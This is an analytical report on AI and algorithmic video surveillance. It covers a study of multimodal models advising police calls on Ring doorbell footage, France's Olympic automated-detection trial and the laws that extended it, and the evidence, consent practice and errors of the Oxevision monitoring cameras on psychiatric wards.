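A model can describe a video correctly and still make a bad recommendation. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this on 928 videos that Ring customers had shared on the company's Neighbors app in 2019. The videos came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas, and each lasted less than a minute and showed one person. According to paid annotators, 39 per cent of the videos showed a theft or an actual or attempted break-in. In the others, the person waited at the door, left or talked to a resident.

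Jain and colleagues gave three models, all long superseded, up to ten frames from each video. In each prompt, they told the model that the camera had recorded "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and then asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" They asked each question three times per video.

| Model | "Yes" to crime | "Yes" to police | "Yes" to police when no crime was shown |
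|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0% | 46% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% |

GPT-4's percentages leave out its refusals, which made up 81 per cent of its responses to the police question. Gemini never confirmed a crime, but nine-tenths of its answers to that question were ambiguous rather than "no".

In one video, which annotators labelled an ordinary visit, a person stood at a door looking through some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked whether to call the police, it answered "yes", because the papers might be somebody else's mail. Jain and colleagues call this "norm inconsistency". The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since people sometimes call the police before a crime has happened. But Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in around 40 per cent of harmless visits, and advice like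 that would be useless to residents and could be dangerous for visitors.

The models also often missed or misjudged what the videos showed. Hundreds of the videos showed a crime, yet the models hardly ever confirmed one. The ten reduced frames may have missed the moment when a hand took the parcel. The word "unfamiliar" also gave the models information that a home camera usually doesn't have, which probably pushed them towards suspicion. Jain and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so there is no human rate to compare with.

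Claude and GPT-4 also gave different types of answer on 77 per cent of the videos that could be compared, although each model mostly gave consistent answers when asked again. A customer's chance of being told to call the police therefore depended heavily on which company's model the camera used.

#### Neighbourhood, skin tone and darkness

Jain and colleagues matched each video to census data for the area. When a video showed no crime, all three models recommended the police about equally often in majority-white and majority-minority neighbourhoods. When it showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police less often in majority-minority neighbourhoods (52 per cent of cases) than in majority-white ones (65 per cent).

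A regression that also accounted for the activity, the time of day, the person's appearance and the area's wealth gave the opposite result. For every ten-point increase in the percentage of white residents, the probability of a "yes" fell by about three percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.6 for Gemini. Claude showed no clear effect. The GPT-4 estimate rests on only 257 videos because of the refusals. Jain and colleagues conclude that the models are more likely to recommend the police in minority neighbourhoods, but for Gemini that conclusion depends on which analysis one trusts. The results do support the claim that answers varied with the neighbourhood, even though nobody had told the models where the videos came from.

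Something in the pictures must have carried that information, but the study did not record clothing, objects or house fronts and cannot identify what it was. GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in white neighbourhoods, while Gemini used the phrase "casing the property" more often in minority ones. The annotations do not record who was making a delivery, so part of this pattern may reflect real differences in the footage.

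Darker skin did not raise the rate of recommendations. Gemini was about six percentage points less likely to answer "yes" for dark-skinned people and more likely to give an ambiguous answer. A developer who tested only for skin-tone bias could have concluded that the system was fair.

The time of day mattered more than either. Filming at night raised the probability of a "yes" by 33 to 48 percentage points, other things being equal. For Gemini and Claude, darkness had a larger effect than any kind of crime. Someone coming home from a late shift would therefore be more likely to get a "yes" than someone doing the same thing in daylight.

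Bias can enter earlier, in the model's description of the scene. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Fraser and Kiritchenko that used computer-generated pictures of crime-related scenes. Captions for pictures of Black men were more likely to mention violence and to include weapons that were not there. A household that received a caption describing a nonexistent weapon might reasonably call the police.

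Newer work suggests that such associations can come from training data, though it did not test home cameras. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a huge collection of web images and captions used to train vision-language models. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern were disproportionately linked with crime-related content. The frequency with which words and groups appeared together in the data predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in two models, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The abstract gives no such figure for race.

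Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five vision-language models for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. The least biased model scored 98 on a scale where 0 means no bias. They also found that bias tests need to word each question in several ways, which weakens any conclusion from a single prompt, including the prompt about "an unfamiliar person".

### Alerts that act by themselves

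Jain and colleagues' models only gave advice, but some current products act on what the camera detects. Ring's *Active Warnings* describes spoken warnings that the camera plays automatically when it detects a person on the property. Ring's January announcement adds that the wording depends on things such as where the person is and what they are doing. The feature is not available in Illinois because of state law.

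Active Warnings are on by default for cameras enrolled in Virtual Security Guard, a service in which human guards watch live video. Ring says that software chooses which events the guards see. If the software wrongly dismisses an event, the guards may never see it. According to Ring's *How Virtual Security Guard Works*, a guard can speak to the person through the camera or ask for the police to be sent.

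A mistaken text alert mostly just worries the camera's owner for a moment, but a mistaken spoken warning is directed at the neighbour or courier walking up the path, who did not sign up for the service and has no way to correct the description.

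## What did France measure when it tried automated detection on crowds and stations?

France allowed automated detection on public cameras for the 2024 Olympic Games. Under Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023, software could alert trained staff to an event, but nobody could base a decision about a person on the alert alone. The law also banned facial recognition, other biometric identification and any link with other sets of personal data.

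The fullest account of the trial is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), which the law required. The committee had an independent president and included members of both houses of parliament, outside experts and representatives of the services that ran the trial. Those services were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Each counted its own alarms by its own criteria, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

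Every system in the trial was a conventional detector. Two companies, Wintics and Videtics, had trained their software beforehand on short labelled clips, and it did not learn from the footage it analysed in use. The committee said the next generation seemed likely to combine large language models with vision-language models, and expected these systems to perform very well but be hard to regulate. Under the 2023 law, for example, software may only report events from a fixed list, so a multimodal model that described a passenger in words would presumably break the law.

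### Eight events and about 800 cameras

An August 2023 decree listed eight events for the software to detect. SNCF and RATP used only four of them: intrusion, crowd movement, crowd density and abandoned objects. The committee judged that the software's technical performance varied greatly between events.

| Event | Committee's verdict | Some causes of errors or unwanted alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a closed area | Broadly satisfactory | Branches, animals, shadows |
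| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | A single step the wrong way |
| Excessive crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | People standing too close together to count |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain | Groups walking calmly in one direction |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | Benches, bins, puddles |
| Weapons (Cannes only) | Uneven | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Car lights, illuminated signs, fountains at sunset |
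| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Objects of similar size, people on the ground by choice |

Some of these verdicts depend on how the event is defined. At the Cannes Christmas market, the weapons alert detected the guns of patrolling soldiers and a toy gun won at a fairground stall. The committee lists both as signs of progress, but the toy would be a false alarm if the alert is meant to detect only real weapons.

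By the end of 2024, the four services had used the software at about 30 events and in about 70 places. The committee reached its total of about 800 cameras by adding the largest number each service used in any one test: 300 each for SNCF and RATP, about 190 for the police and 17 in Cannes. The services used more different cameras than that overall, because RATP alone rotated through 830 during the Games.

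Before the trial, the national testing laboratory LNE ran five competing products on footage prepared by the interior ministry. The test results made up about 37 per cent of each product's technical mark, which in turn made up 60 per cent of the final score. Measured performance therefore counted for about 22 per cent of the final score, compared with 40 per cent for price. Under the rules of the contract, the police, SNCF and RATP all received the Wintics product, and only Cannes used the one from Videtics.

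The software performed differently on real cameras than in the laboratory, so staff had to calibrate each camera. They drew the zone to be watched on the camera's image and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. Perspective made the zones hard to draw. The head and chest of a passenger standing on a platform could appear to be over the track, and the software then reported an intrusion. At SNCF stations, it also reported people getting on and off trains.

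The services had calibrated the cameras in fine weather before the Games, and had to switch some off for a time when heavy rain fell at the start. The software was less effective at night, and if a knock or maintenance work moved a camera, staff had to calibrate it again. It worked better in metro corridors and other enclosed spaces than in the open. An interior ministry official had to be present during calibration, so Cannes had only four days to calibrate before its film festival in May 2024.

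### Correct alarms that nobody needed

Like TfL at Willesden Green, the committee distinguishes false alarms from correct alarms that need no response, such as an alert for a maintenance worker on the tracks. In the table below, an alarm is "correct" if the named event happened and "useful" if the operator found the alarm relevant to its work. The metro figures are for the Olympics.

| Operator and event | Alarms | Correct | False | Useful |
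|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 168 | 21 |
| Cannes film festival, all events | 37,194 | – | – | None needed an officer on the ground |

About three-quarters of RATP's 2,085 alarms were correct, but only 14, or about one in 150, were useful. The software ran for 20 days on 300 cameras at a time and raised about 100 alarms a day, or one per camera every three days. Staff can handle that many, but they would find a useful one less than once a day.

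The crowd-density alerts had the highest precision in the table, at 88 per cent, but the lowest share of useful alarms. One likely reason is that staff already knew about the crowds. The Games brought an exceptional number of police, soldiers, transport staff and volunteers into stations and venues, and the committee found the software less useful then than at ordinary matches and concerts. Alerts may therefore be more useful at a quiet station with few staff than they were in the trial.

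SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects were much less accurate, with a precision of 38 per cent. Station furniture caused 94 of the 168 false alarms, and things like reflections, puddles and changes in the light caused another 35. Of the 102 correct alarms, 81 were of no use because the objects were cleaning or maintenance equipment. SNCF counted an object as relevant if it was dangerous in itself, such as a gas canister, or if staff could not see what was inside it, as with a suitcase or an opaque bin bag. The 21 useful alarms were therefore for objects worth checking, not necessarily dangerous ones.

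Better training on SNCF's own equipment could remove many of the unwanted alarms. If the software had ignored all furniture and maintenance equipment but still reported everything else, SNCF would have had 95 alarms, and more than one in five would have been useful. That is an upper limit, because software that ignores benches may also miss a bag left under one.

The problem in Cannes was the number of alarms. Over the 13 days of the festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms from 17 cameras, an average of one every 30 seconds. The town monitored them around the clock, with one officer on each shift. Many were probably repeats, since the committee found that a single worker or object could set off a whole series, but the officer had little time to find out which ones. The software also did not mark the person or object that had triggered the alarm, so the officer had to search the picture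 for it.

Few alarms led to action anywhere. Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in their *Rapport d'information*, count one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, mainly for intrusions. One alert led an SNCF operator to somebody who had entered a closed tunnel. Another showed a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord, whom police later stopped. The whole trial cost about €0.9 million, or roughly €110,000 per intervention, though a longer trial would have spread the setup cost over more interventions.

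Dumont and de La Gontrie argue that interventions should not be the only measure, because an alert can help even when the operator only needs to take a second look. That is reasonable for an unattended bag, which somebody can often check on another camera. But it makes success harder to define, since almost any alarm leads somebody to take a second look.

The software was more useful where nobody was supposed to be. At the rowing and canoeing venue of Vaires-sur-Marne, the police used it to watch the far bank of the river, which was closed to the public. The committee saw many false alarms there from branches, animals and insects, but any person who appeared was worth checking. In a busy station, by contrast, most of the people and bags that match an alert's settings are harmless.

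### People on the ground

The software could not reliably distinguish people who had fallen, the only ones the decree covers, from people who were on the ground by choice. The multimodal models that Schneider and colleagues tested had the same difficulty. While the Paris police were setting up the alert, the software also confused people with any object of similar size in the street. False alarms were so frequent that the police never used the alert in live operation, and Cannes was the only place that did.

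The software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, in particular homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee considered this mistake more serious than confusing furniture with luggage. An operator can see at once from the picture that the "object" is a person. But somebody who sits in the same corner of a station every day could set off the alarm repeatedly, and staff would look at them each time, although sitting in a station is not among the eight events.

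Part of the difficulty is that the software treated an object as abandoned, and raised an alarm, if nobody was near it for a set time, such as a minute. If the owner was sitting down, half hidden by the luggage or dressed in a colour close to the floor's, the software could miss them and raise a false alarm. If the owner had left and a stranger stood beside the bag, the software could mistake the stranger for the owner and report nothing. It worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is rare in a large station.

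The privacy rules made this harder to fix. The software was not allowed to identify anyone, so it could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger. In a European project called Prevent, SNCF and RATP had been working on a method that matched bags with their owners by clothing colour and general shape, without biometric data. They cancelled their 2024 tests, partly because the 2023 law did not permit this matching either.

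### Fewer alarms, unknown misses

During calibration, the services also set the alert thresholds, often at levels that kept the number of alarms low. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it had no such alarm during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. For crowd density, a typical setting required more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. This produced no density alerts at the Cannes film festival. SNCF reported 100 per cent precision for crowd density during the Games, but a high threshold makes that figure much easier to reach.

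Another way to reduce alarms is to block repeats for a set time after each one, though a second event during that pause could go unreported. RATP settled on 30 seconds for alerts of the same kind from the same zone, because its stations were so busy that a longer pause might have hidden something important.

The number of events the software missed because of these settings is unknown, because the services hardly ever counted misses. The committee asked several times for a count of misses in at least a sample of the footage, but only some services did one, and only occasionally.

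SNCF compared the alarms with its own incident records, but these contained no incident of a relevant type at the times and on the cameras in the trial, so there was no recorded event on which to test the software. SNCF also looked into problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to measure crowd density could have shown overcrowding. The software had not failed on the pictures it received, but an operator relying on it would have had no warning.

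The Paris police made no such comparison until the committee visited Vaires-sur-Marne. The software had detected two police patrols in the closed area, and the committee asked whether there had been others. A later check showed that there had been no others that day. Two patrols are too few to show much, since a system that catches only one intruder in six would detect both in about one in 36 such tests.

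The committee would also have liked staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area. Staged tests are more convincing here than for falls, because a suitcase an employee leaves on a platform looks the same as one a traveller has forgotten. A few dozen such tests at each station would have given at least a rough figure for sensitivity. The trial produced figures for precision and usefulness but none for sensitivity.

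### Two readings of the results

The committee concluded that the software had limited but real operational value, and that the trial as designed and carried out did not infringe civil liberties. It did not recommend an extension. It regarded the choice between ending the trial, extending it and making it permanent as a political one outside its remit.

Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and proposed continuing the trial with changes. They wanted to allow its use beyond sporting and cultural events and give the services more freedom to choose and set up their software. In return, they asked for better training, more information for the public and a clearer method of evaluation. All four services wanted to keep the software or at least extend the trial. SNCF's interest is understandable, because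 it has about 70,000 cameras in stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them.

Supporters could also point to the short preparation time. In the law committee of the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, the member presenting the bill on the 2030 Games argued that time pressure had affected both the choice of software in 2024 and its calibration, and that only a longer trial would show its full potential. Supporters could also cite nine inspections by the data protection authority, CNIL, which found that the services had kept to the permitted uses, though its files were still open when the senators reported. The evaluation committee found one procedural breach, in which the police published an authorisation five days after they started using the software.

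Opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same trial. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, members of the Ecologist group in the lower house, argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net objects to the technology itself. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), it describes the software as a tool that analyses people's behaviour to find "suspects", and accuses governments of introducing it in small steps that prevent a real public debate.

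The association and the evaluation committee disagree about what the software does. According to the committee, the systems in the trial only reported situations that could put people at risk and did not analyse behaviour or emotions. But walking against the flow of a crowd is both a situation and a behaviour, so the two are hard to separate. The committee's description fits a count of people per square metre much better than it fits an alert about one person on the ground.

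The opponents have the stronger argument on effectiveness so far, because the evidence of a benefit is weak. The software raised 14 useful alarms in 20 days on the metro, and there were eight interventions in the whole trial. The trial was short and took place largely at events full of police, so it does not prove that the software is useless. A longer trial would help settle the question only if the services also counted the events that the software missed.

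### The law in December 2026

The first authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. French law then had no provision for this kind of live detection for almost a year. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, a law of 20 March 2026 on the next Olympic Games in France revived the trial until 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games.

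A further extension soon followed in a public-order bill known as RIPOST. The Sénat (2026) debated the relevant article in May. In the lower house, the government proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to restore the article and move the end date to 31 December 2030, the date that Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues also proposed. The Ecologists tried unsuccessfully to keep 2027, as did Fégné, Garot and colleagues for the Socialist group. Parliament adopted the law in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, as RTL (2026) reported in *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*.

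The extension to 2030 is therefore now law. According to La Quadrature du Net, it is in article 50, which also widens the trial in two ways. The authorities could previously use the software only for events, but they may now also use it around buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. An authorisation can also last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net expects this to make the surveillance almost permanent in some places. The extent will depend largely on a list of places that the government had not published by September.

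The association also asked whether the evaluation committee would continue its work. The government's amendment kept the 2023 law's paragraph on evaluation and changed its date to 2030, so Parliament will presumably get another report.

Shops remain outside the trial. La Quadrature du Net reports that a joint committee of the two houses rejected Midy's attempt to add shop cameras to the RIPOST law, and that his separate bill has stalled. Many shops nevertheless use software to detect suspicious gestures, including a product from the company Veesion. In June 2024, a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, rejected Veesion's urgent application against CNIL's finding that the product did not comply with data protection law. A broader bill, introduced in the Senate in May and listed by the Assemblée nationale as *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection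 algorithmique* (2026), would make algorithmic video surveillance generally available. The EU AI Act applies alongside French law, whatever Parliament decides.

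## What do errors mean for people monitored in bedrooms, hospital wards and toilets?

In the French trial, a false alarm usually took up a few seconds of an operator's time at a screen. In a bedroom, a false alarm can bring up a picture of somebody who is asleep or undressed, or send a nurse into the room, and a missed emergency can be fatal.

The best-documented case is Oxevision, a camera system for psychiatric wards in England made by LIO, formerly called Oxehealth. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it, according to Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Oxevision is not known to use a multimodal model, so the evidence about it concerns a conventional detector, but a wrong alert would affect the patient in much the same way with either kind of software.

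### What the camera measures and who sees the picture

The infrared camera sits in a housing in the patient's bedroom, or in a seclusion room, where staff isolate patients who may hurt others. It estimates the pulse from slight changes in the skin as blood passes through it, and also measures the breathing rate. The system tracks patients' location and activity, and alerts staff when an incident may be under way. The alerts therefore seem to depend on signs of risk, such as the patient's location, and not on recognising self-harm itself. In that respect they resemble TfL's bench alert.

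Staff check on patients using a tablet, which shows 15 seconds of clear video for a routine check and blurred footage after an alert, according to Health Technology Wales' *Topic Exploration Report* (2024). North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025) explains that the system also records clear video and deletes it after 24 hours unless somebody requests it for an investigation. Clear footage of what a nurse saw blurred therefore still exists for a day. In October 2025, when a lawyer asked LIO's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes".

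That exchange took place at the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into deaths under Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. The inquiry asked two statisticians from the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess 45 papers on Oxevision. They concluded that its pulse and breathing measurements can match those taken by ward staff, but only if the patient keeps still, enough skin is visible and the patient's skin tone is within the range tested. Tattoos can also interfere. Agitated patients are therefore among the hardest to measure, though they may be the ones staff most want to check from a distance.

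### Does it prevent harm?

Nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision in psychiatric wards. The most influential study is *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health*, by Ndebele, Wright and colleagues (2024). They counted self-harm incidents in bedrooms on one male and one female ward, before and after the system went live, and compared the change with that on control wards without it. The study took place at a single trust in Coventry and Warwickshire, and Oxehealth employees took part in it.

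Bedroom self-harm fell by 44 per cent relative to the control wards, and incidents involving ligatures fell by 48 per cent. On the Oxevision wards alone, the fall in self-harm was only 22 per cent. The two figures for self-harm fit together like this:

relative rate = (after ÷ before, Oxevision wards) ÷ (after ÷ before, control wards)

0.56 = 0.78 ÷ 1.39

Self-harm on the control wards must therefore have risen by about 39 per cent, and nobody knows why. If it had stayed level there, the result would have been the 22 per cent fall. That fall could easily be due to chance, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 100 per cent fall in bedroom self-harm to a 19 per cent increase.

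In a published critique, Chua argued that comparing a decrease on one ward with an increase on another exaggerates the benefit. That goes a little too far, because a control group is meant to show what would have happened without the system. Donnelly told the inquiry that an increase across many control wards would have made the 22 per cent decrease more impressive. With so few wards, though, a change in the mix of patients could explain it, and Ndebele and colleagues did not assign the system to wards at random.

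The study also counted only incidents in bedrooms. If some patients responded to the camera by harming themselves elsewhere, such as in a bathroom, the count would fall without anyone being safer. There is no evidence that this happened in Coventry and Warwickshire, but a count for the whole ward would have shown whether it did.

The other studies of the camera's effects are weaker. An earlier one by Ndebele and colleagues compared a year before installation with a year after it in a 12-bedroom psychiatric intensive care unit for men. Assaults and the use of rapid tranquillisation fell, but the fall in bedroom assaults was not statistically significant. The study had no control ward and covered only 31 patients, and two of its authors worked for Oxehealth. Wright and Singh reported fewer night-time falls and fewer trips to emergency departments on two dementia wards, again without a control.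 Staff hours spent on close observation fell by 71 per cent, but the hospital changed its observation policy during the study, so the camera may have contributed little to this reduction.

Kekic and colleagues combined incident data from several trusts. A journal retracted their first version because they had not listed their employment by Oxehealth as a conflict of interest, although they had given it as their affiliation. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The 2026 version covers six trusts and reports a "promising association" with fewer incidents. Pooling the data makes the sample larger but does not add the control wards that the original comparisons lacked.

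Reviews have not added much independent evidence. NHS England commissioned a rapid review, as a minister confirmed in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Oxevision* (2025). That review, Griffiths and colleagues' *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (2024), examined 32 studies of surveillance in psychiatric wards, including ordinary CCTV. The reviewers found the results too varied to combine, and too little evidence to show that the technology improved safety or cut costs. In nine of the studies, authors declared a conflict of interest.

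The consultancy SQW wrote a second review, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), for England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, drawing on 68 documents and 11 interviews. SQW first reported to the regulator in March 2024, so publication in August 2025 did not bring newer evidence. Most of the review's evidence on self-harm came from one study, with the same reductions of 44 and 48 per cent. Health Technology Wales also relied on that study, along with two economic models from the same trust. Most of these documents repeat one result from two wards, so a hospital manager who reads them all may wrongly think that several sources confirm the effect.

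The studies measured incidents, costs and opinions, so they don't show how often the system makes errors. The regulator's summary and the Welsh report give no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for the alerts, and Donnelly and Christodoulou mentioned none when they explained the main studies to the inquiry's lawyer. LIO has counted 1,774 incidents in which it says the system helped staff respond to a patient at risk of serious harm. Alerts may well have saved some of those patients' lives. But the figure counts only successes, and is given without the number of incidents the system missed or the number of false alarms staff answered.

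### When the alarm is false

A false alarm makes a nurse look at a blurred picture, go to the room, or both. The patient may be asleep, getting dressed or sitting somewhere the software classifies as risky. The burden also depends on what would have happened without the system, because psychiatric wards already lack privacy. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (Dewa et al., 2023) describes a high-security hospital where staff look through the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes. Repeated checks of pulse and breathing can keep patients awake, and researchers have linked them to agitation and aggression.

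Checks every 15 minutes come to 32 in an eight-hour night. If a camera replaced all of them and raised three false alarms, the patient would sleep much better. If staff carried on with every check, the patient would be interrupted 35 times instead of 32, while also being monitored by a camera. Staff in North Staffordshire's intensive care unit reported that patients slept better once staff no longer had to enter bedrooms for 15-minute checks. Other trusts have told staff that Oxevision is only a safety net between the required observations. That rule limits the harm when the software misses something, but patients lose part of the improvement in sleep. A sensible compromise is for a nurse to keep looking in, with the camera used only to avoid waking someone for a pulse reading.

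For some patients, the number of false alarms may matter less than whether the alarms seem to confirm a fear of being watched. If somebody already has that fear, a nurse who appears after an unremarkable movement may seem like proof. Sophie Alderman, who was 27, had a severe mental illness that contributed to a fear of being spied on. She killed herself in a hospital in Rochford, Essex, in August 2022. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that Oxevision had contributed to her daughter's paranoia.

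In the study by Ndebele and colleagues, patients generally found the system acceptable and felt that it made them safer. Fourteen of 15 staff said it helped them give better care, and all of those who responded said it had picked up incidents they would otherwise have missed. NSUN, a network led by people who have used mental health services, objects that patients often feel reassured because they have an exaggerated idea of what the technology can do. Donnelly made the more general point that people may find something acceptable or unacceptable because they only partly understand it. Patients who feel safe because of a camera should at least know how often its alerts are wrong, but no trust can currently tell them this from the published studies.

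The sharpest disagreement concerns the high-security hospital. Porter and Edwards criticised Dewa's study in *Surveillance is not safety*. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) replied that their interview findings had included patients' paranoia and anxiety as well as the benefits, and that patients had helped to design the study. Both sides can be right, because a system may calm one patient and frighten another, and an average satisfaction score would hide that difference.

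A false alarm can also affect someone's care after the nurse has left. On North Staffordshire's ward for older people, staff used Oxevision to support putting patients under closer observation after a fall. This is useful if the patient fell, but if they had only knelt to look for a slipper, it would mean days of unnecessary observation.

### When nobody comes

The deaths that the Lampard Inquiry has heard about show that a correct alert can still fail to protect a patient. Nina Ali, a lawyer who represents 120 victims at the inquiry, says that before Elise Sebastian died, staff muted alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. Sophie Alderman's mother has spoken of an alert "that no-one answered". A laboratory test would count these alerts as correct detections, but on these accounts they made the patients no safer.

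In 2021, North East London NHS Foundation Trust (NELFT) prepared a safety report on its first Oxevision installation. It identified risks including wrong data on the screen, tampering with the sensor, and users not acting when a patient's location or activity signalled danger. The trust judged all the risks acceptable, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026).

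Staff may also check patients less often because they trust the camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary checks catch 80 per cent of emergencies in time and a camera catches 70 per cent independently. Together they catch 94 per cent:

1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94

If staff relax their checks and catch only 40 per cent that way, the combined figure drops to 82 per cent, still slightly better than having no camera. But if staff also ignore half of the camera's correct alerts, it drops to 61 per cent. The ward is then less safe than before it bought the system, although the software's sensitivity has not changed.

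Trusts face financial pressure to reduce staff observation. Malcolm and colleagues estimated that Oxevision would save £72,286 a year for each psychiatric intensive care ward, mainly because each patient would need 36 fewer hours of one-to-one observation a year. The estimate assumed a 7 per cent reduction in those hours, but the confidence interval included a 41 per cent increase. When Malcolm and colleagues kept only the statistically significant effects, the saving fell to £1,140. Oxehealth had paid the consultancy that built the model. A trust that buys the system to save money therefore needs to reduce staff observation, which its safety policy may forbid.

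Essex's trust has said it never intended the technology to replace staff. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports that the trust dismissed three people after a patient's death in March 2023. Dismissals may sometimes be justified, but they do not show whether the alerts were so frequent or so often wrong that other staff would have ignored them too. To find out, the trust would need a log of every alert, what a nurse found in the room and how long it took.

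### Consent from people who cannot leave

In 2025, NHS England published eight principles for digital technology on psychiatric wards. Trusts must respect patients' human rights and base the technology's use on consent or, for patients who cannot decide, on what is best for them. They must give patients fair access to it, involve them in choosing and evaluating it, and make sure it supports personal care. Staff may use it to manage risk only where that is proportionate. Trusts must assess the evidence before buying the technology and measure its effects on patients afterwards.

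North Staffordshire checked its two pilot wards against these principles. Its figures for admissions between November 2024 and February 2025 show how differently consent works on the two wards.

| | Intensive care | Older people's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 39 | 27 |
| Consented | 22 | 2 |
| Could not decide for themselves | 16 | 24 |
| Refused | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1 |

Only one patient refused, but this is not strong evidence of support, because 40 of the 66 could not give or withhold consent and staff decided for them. The trust recorded its reasons in clinical notes that were hard to search, so it could not easily check how often staff had switched the camera on against a patient's likely wishes. When the pilot began, the trust had no way to audit consent.

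In response to the principle on evidence, the North Staffordshire trust cited a "significant body of peer-reviewed literature", including an economic study by Buckley and colleagues (2024). The journal retracted that study in July 2026 because of unjustified assumptions, inconsistent data and a risk of bias. The trust could not have known about the retraction, but it could have read the study's funding statement, which said that Oxevision had been jointly involved in the decision to publish.

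A patient in Essex known as Miss B complained about the use of Oxevision in her care, and her case reached the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS. In March 2026 the ombudsman told the NHS trust to pay her compensation and change its policies, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). The trust considered pausing the system but kept it with new controls. The camera now stays off unless the patient gives informed consent.

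Other trusts have drawn quite different conclusions:

| Trust | Use by mid-2026 | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Kept after a rapid review | Off until the patient agrees |
| Oxford Health | In 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, but staff can override a patient who lacks capacity |
| North East London | Ended on most wards, kept in seclusion and police assessment rooms | On by default in those rooms |
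| East London | In seclusion areas only, on 13 wards | Not always sought |
| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Not sought while in use |

NELFT gave the fullest reasons for stopping. Its July 2025 review found too little evidence that the system worked and little sign that patients had given free and informed consent. It also raised concerns about safety and harm to the relationship between patients and staff. The reviewers recommended phasing the system out in seclusion rooms as well, but a later paper recommended keeping it there to monitor pulse and breathing. South London and Maudsley stopped because one monitored room closed and the placement of a patient whose whole ward had Oxevision ended.

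Oxford Health expanded the system despite its own doubts. After the first pilot, it reported that the supplier needed to be more open, and it had to suspend testing twice. Its later analysis found mostly positive feedback from staff and patients, but the loss of some clinical computer systems limited what it could measure. On the evidence given to the inquiry, none of these trusts based its decision on a count of false and missed alerts.

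The rules tend to be weakest for people in seclusion. East London, where patients in seclusion cannot opt out unless clinicians agree, argues that they are often too unwell or distressed to discuss consent, and that waiting could delay monitoring they need. That is reasonable in the first hours of a crisis, but it is a poor reason to leave a camera on once the patient is calm enough to be asked.

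Consent also does not justify using a system that does not work. Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026) quotes the objection that patients can give meaningful consent only to something with a clinical justification. It also reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, has opened an investigation into the company.

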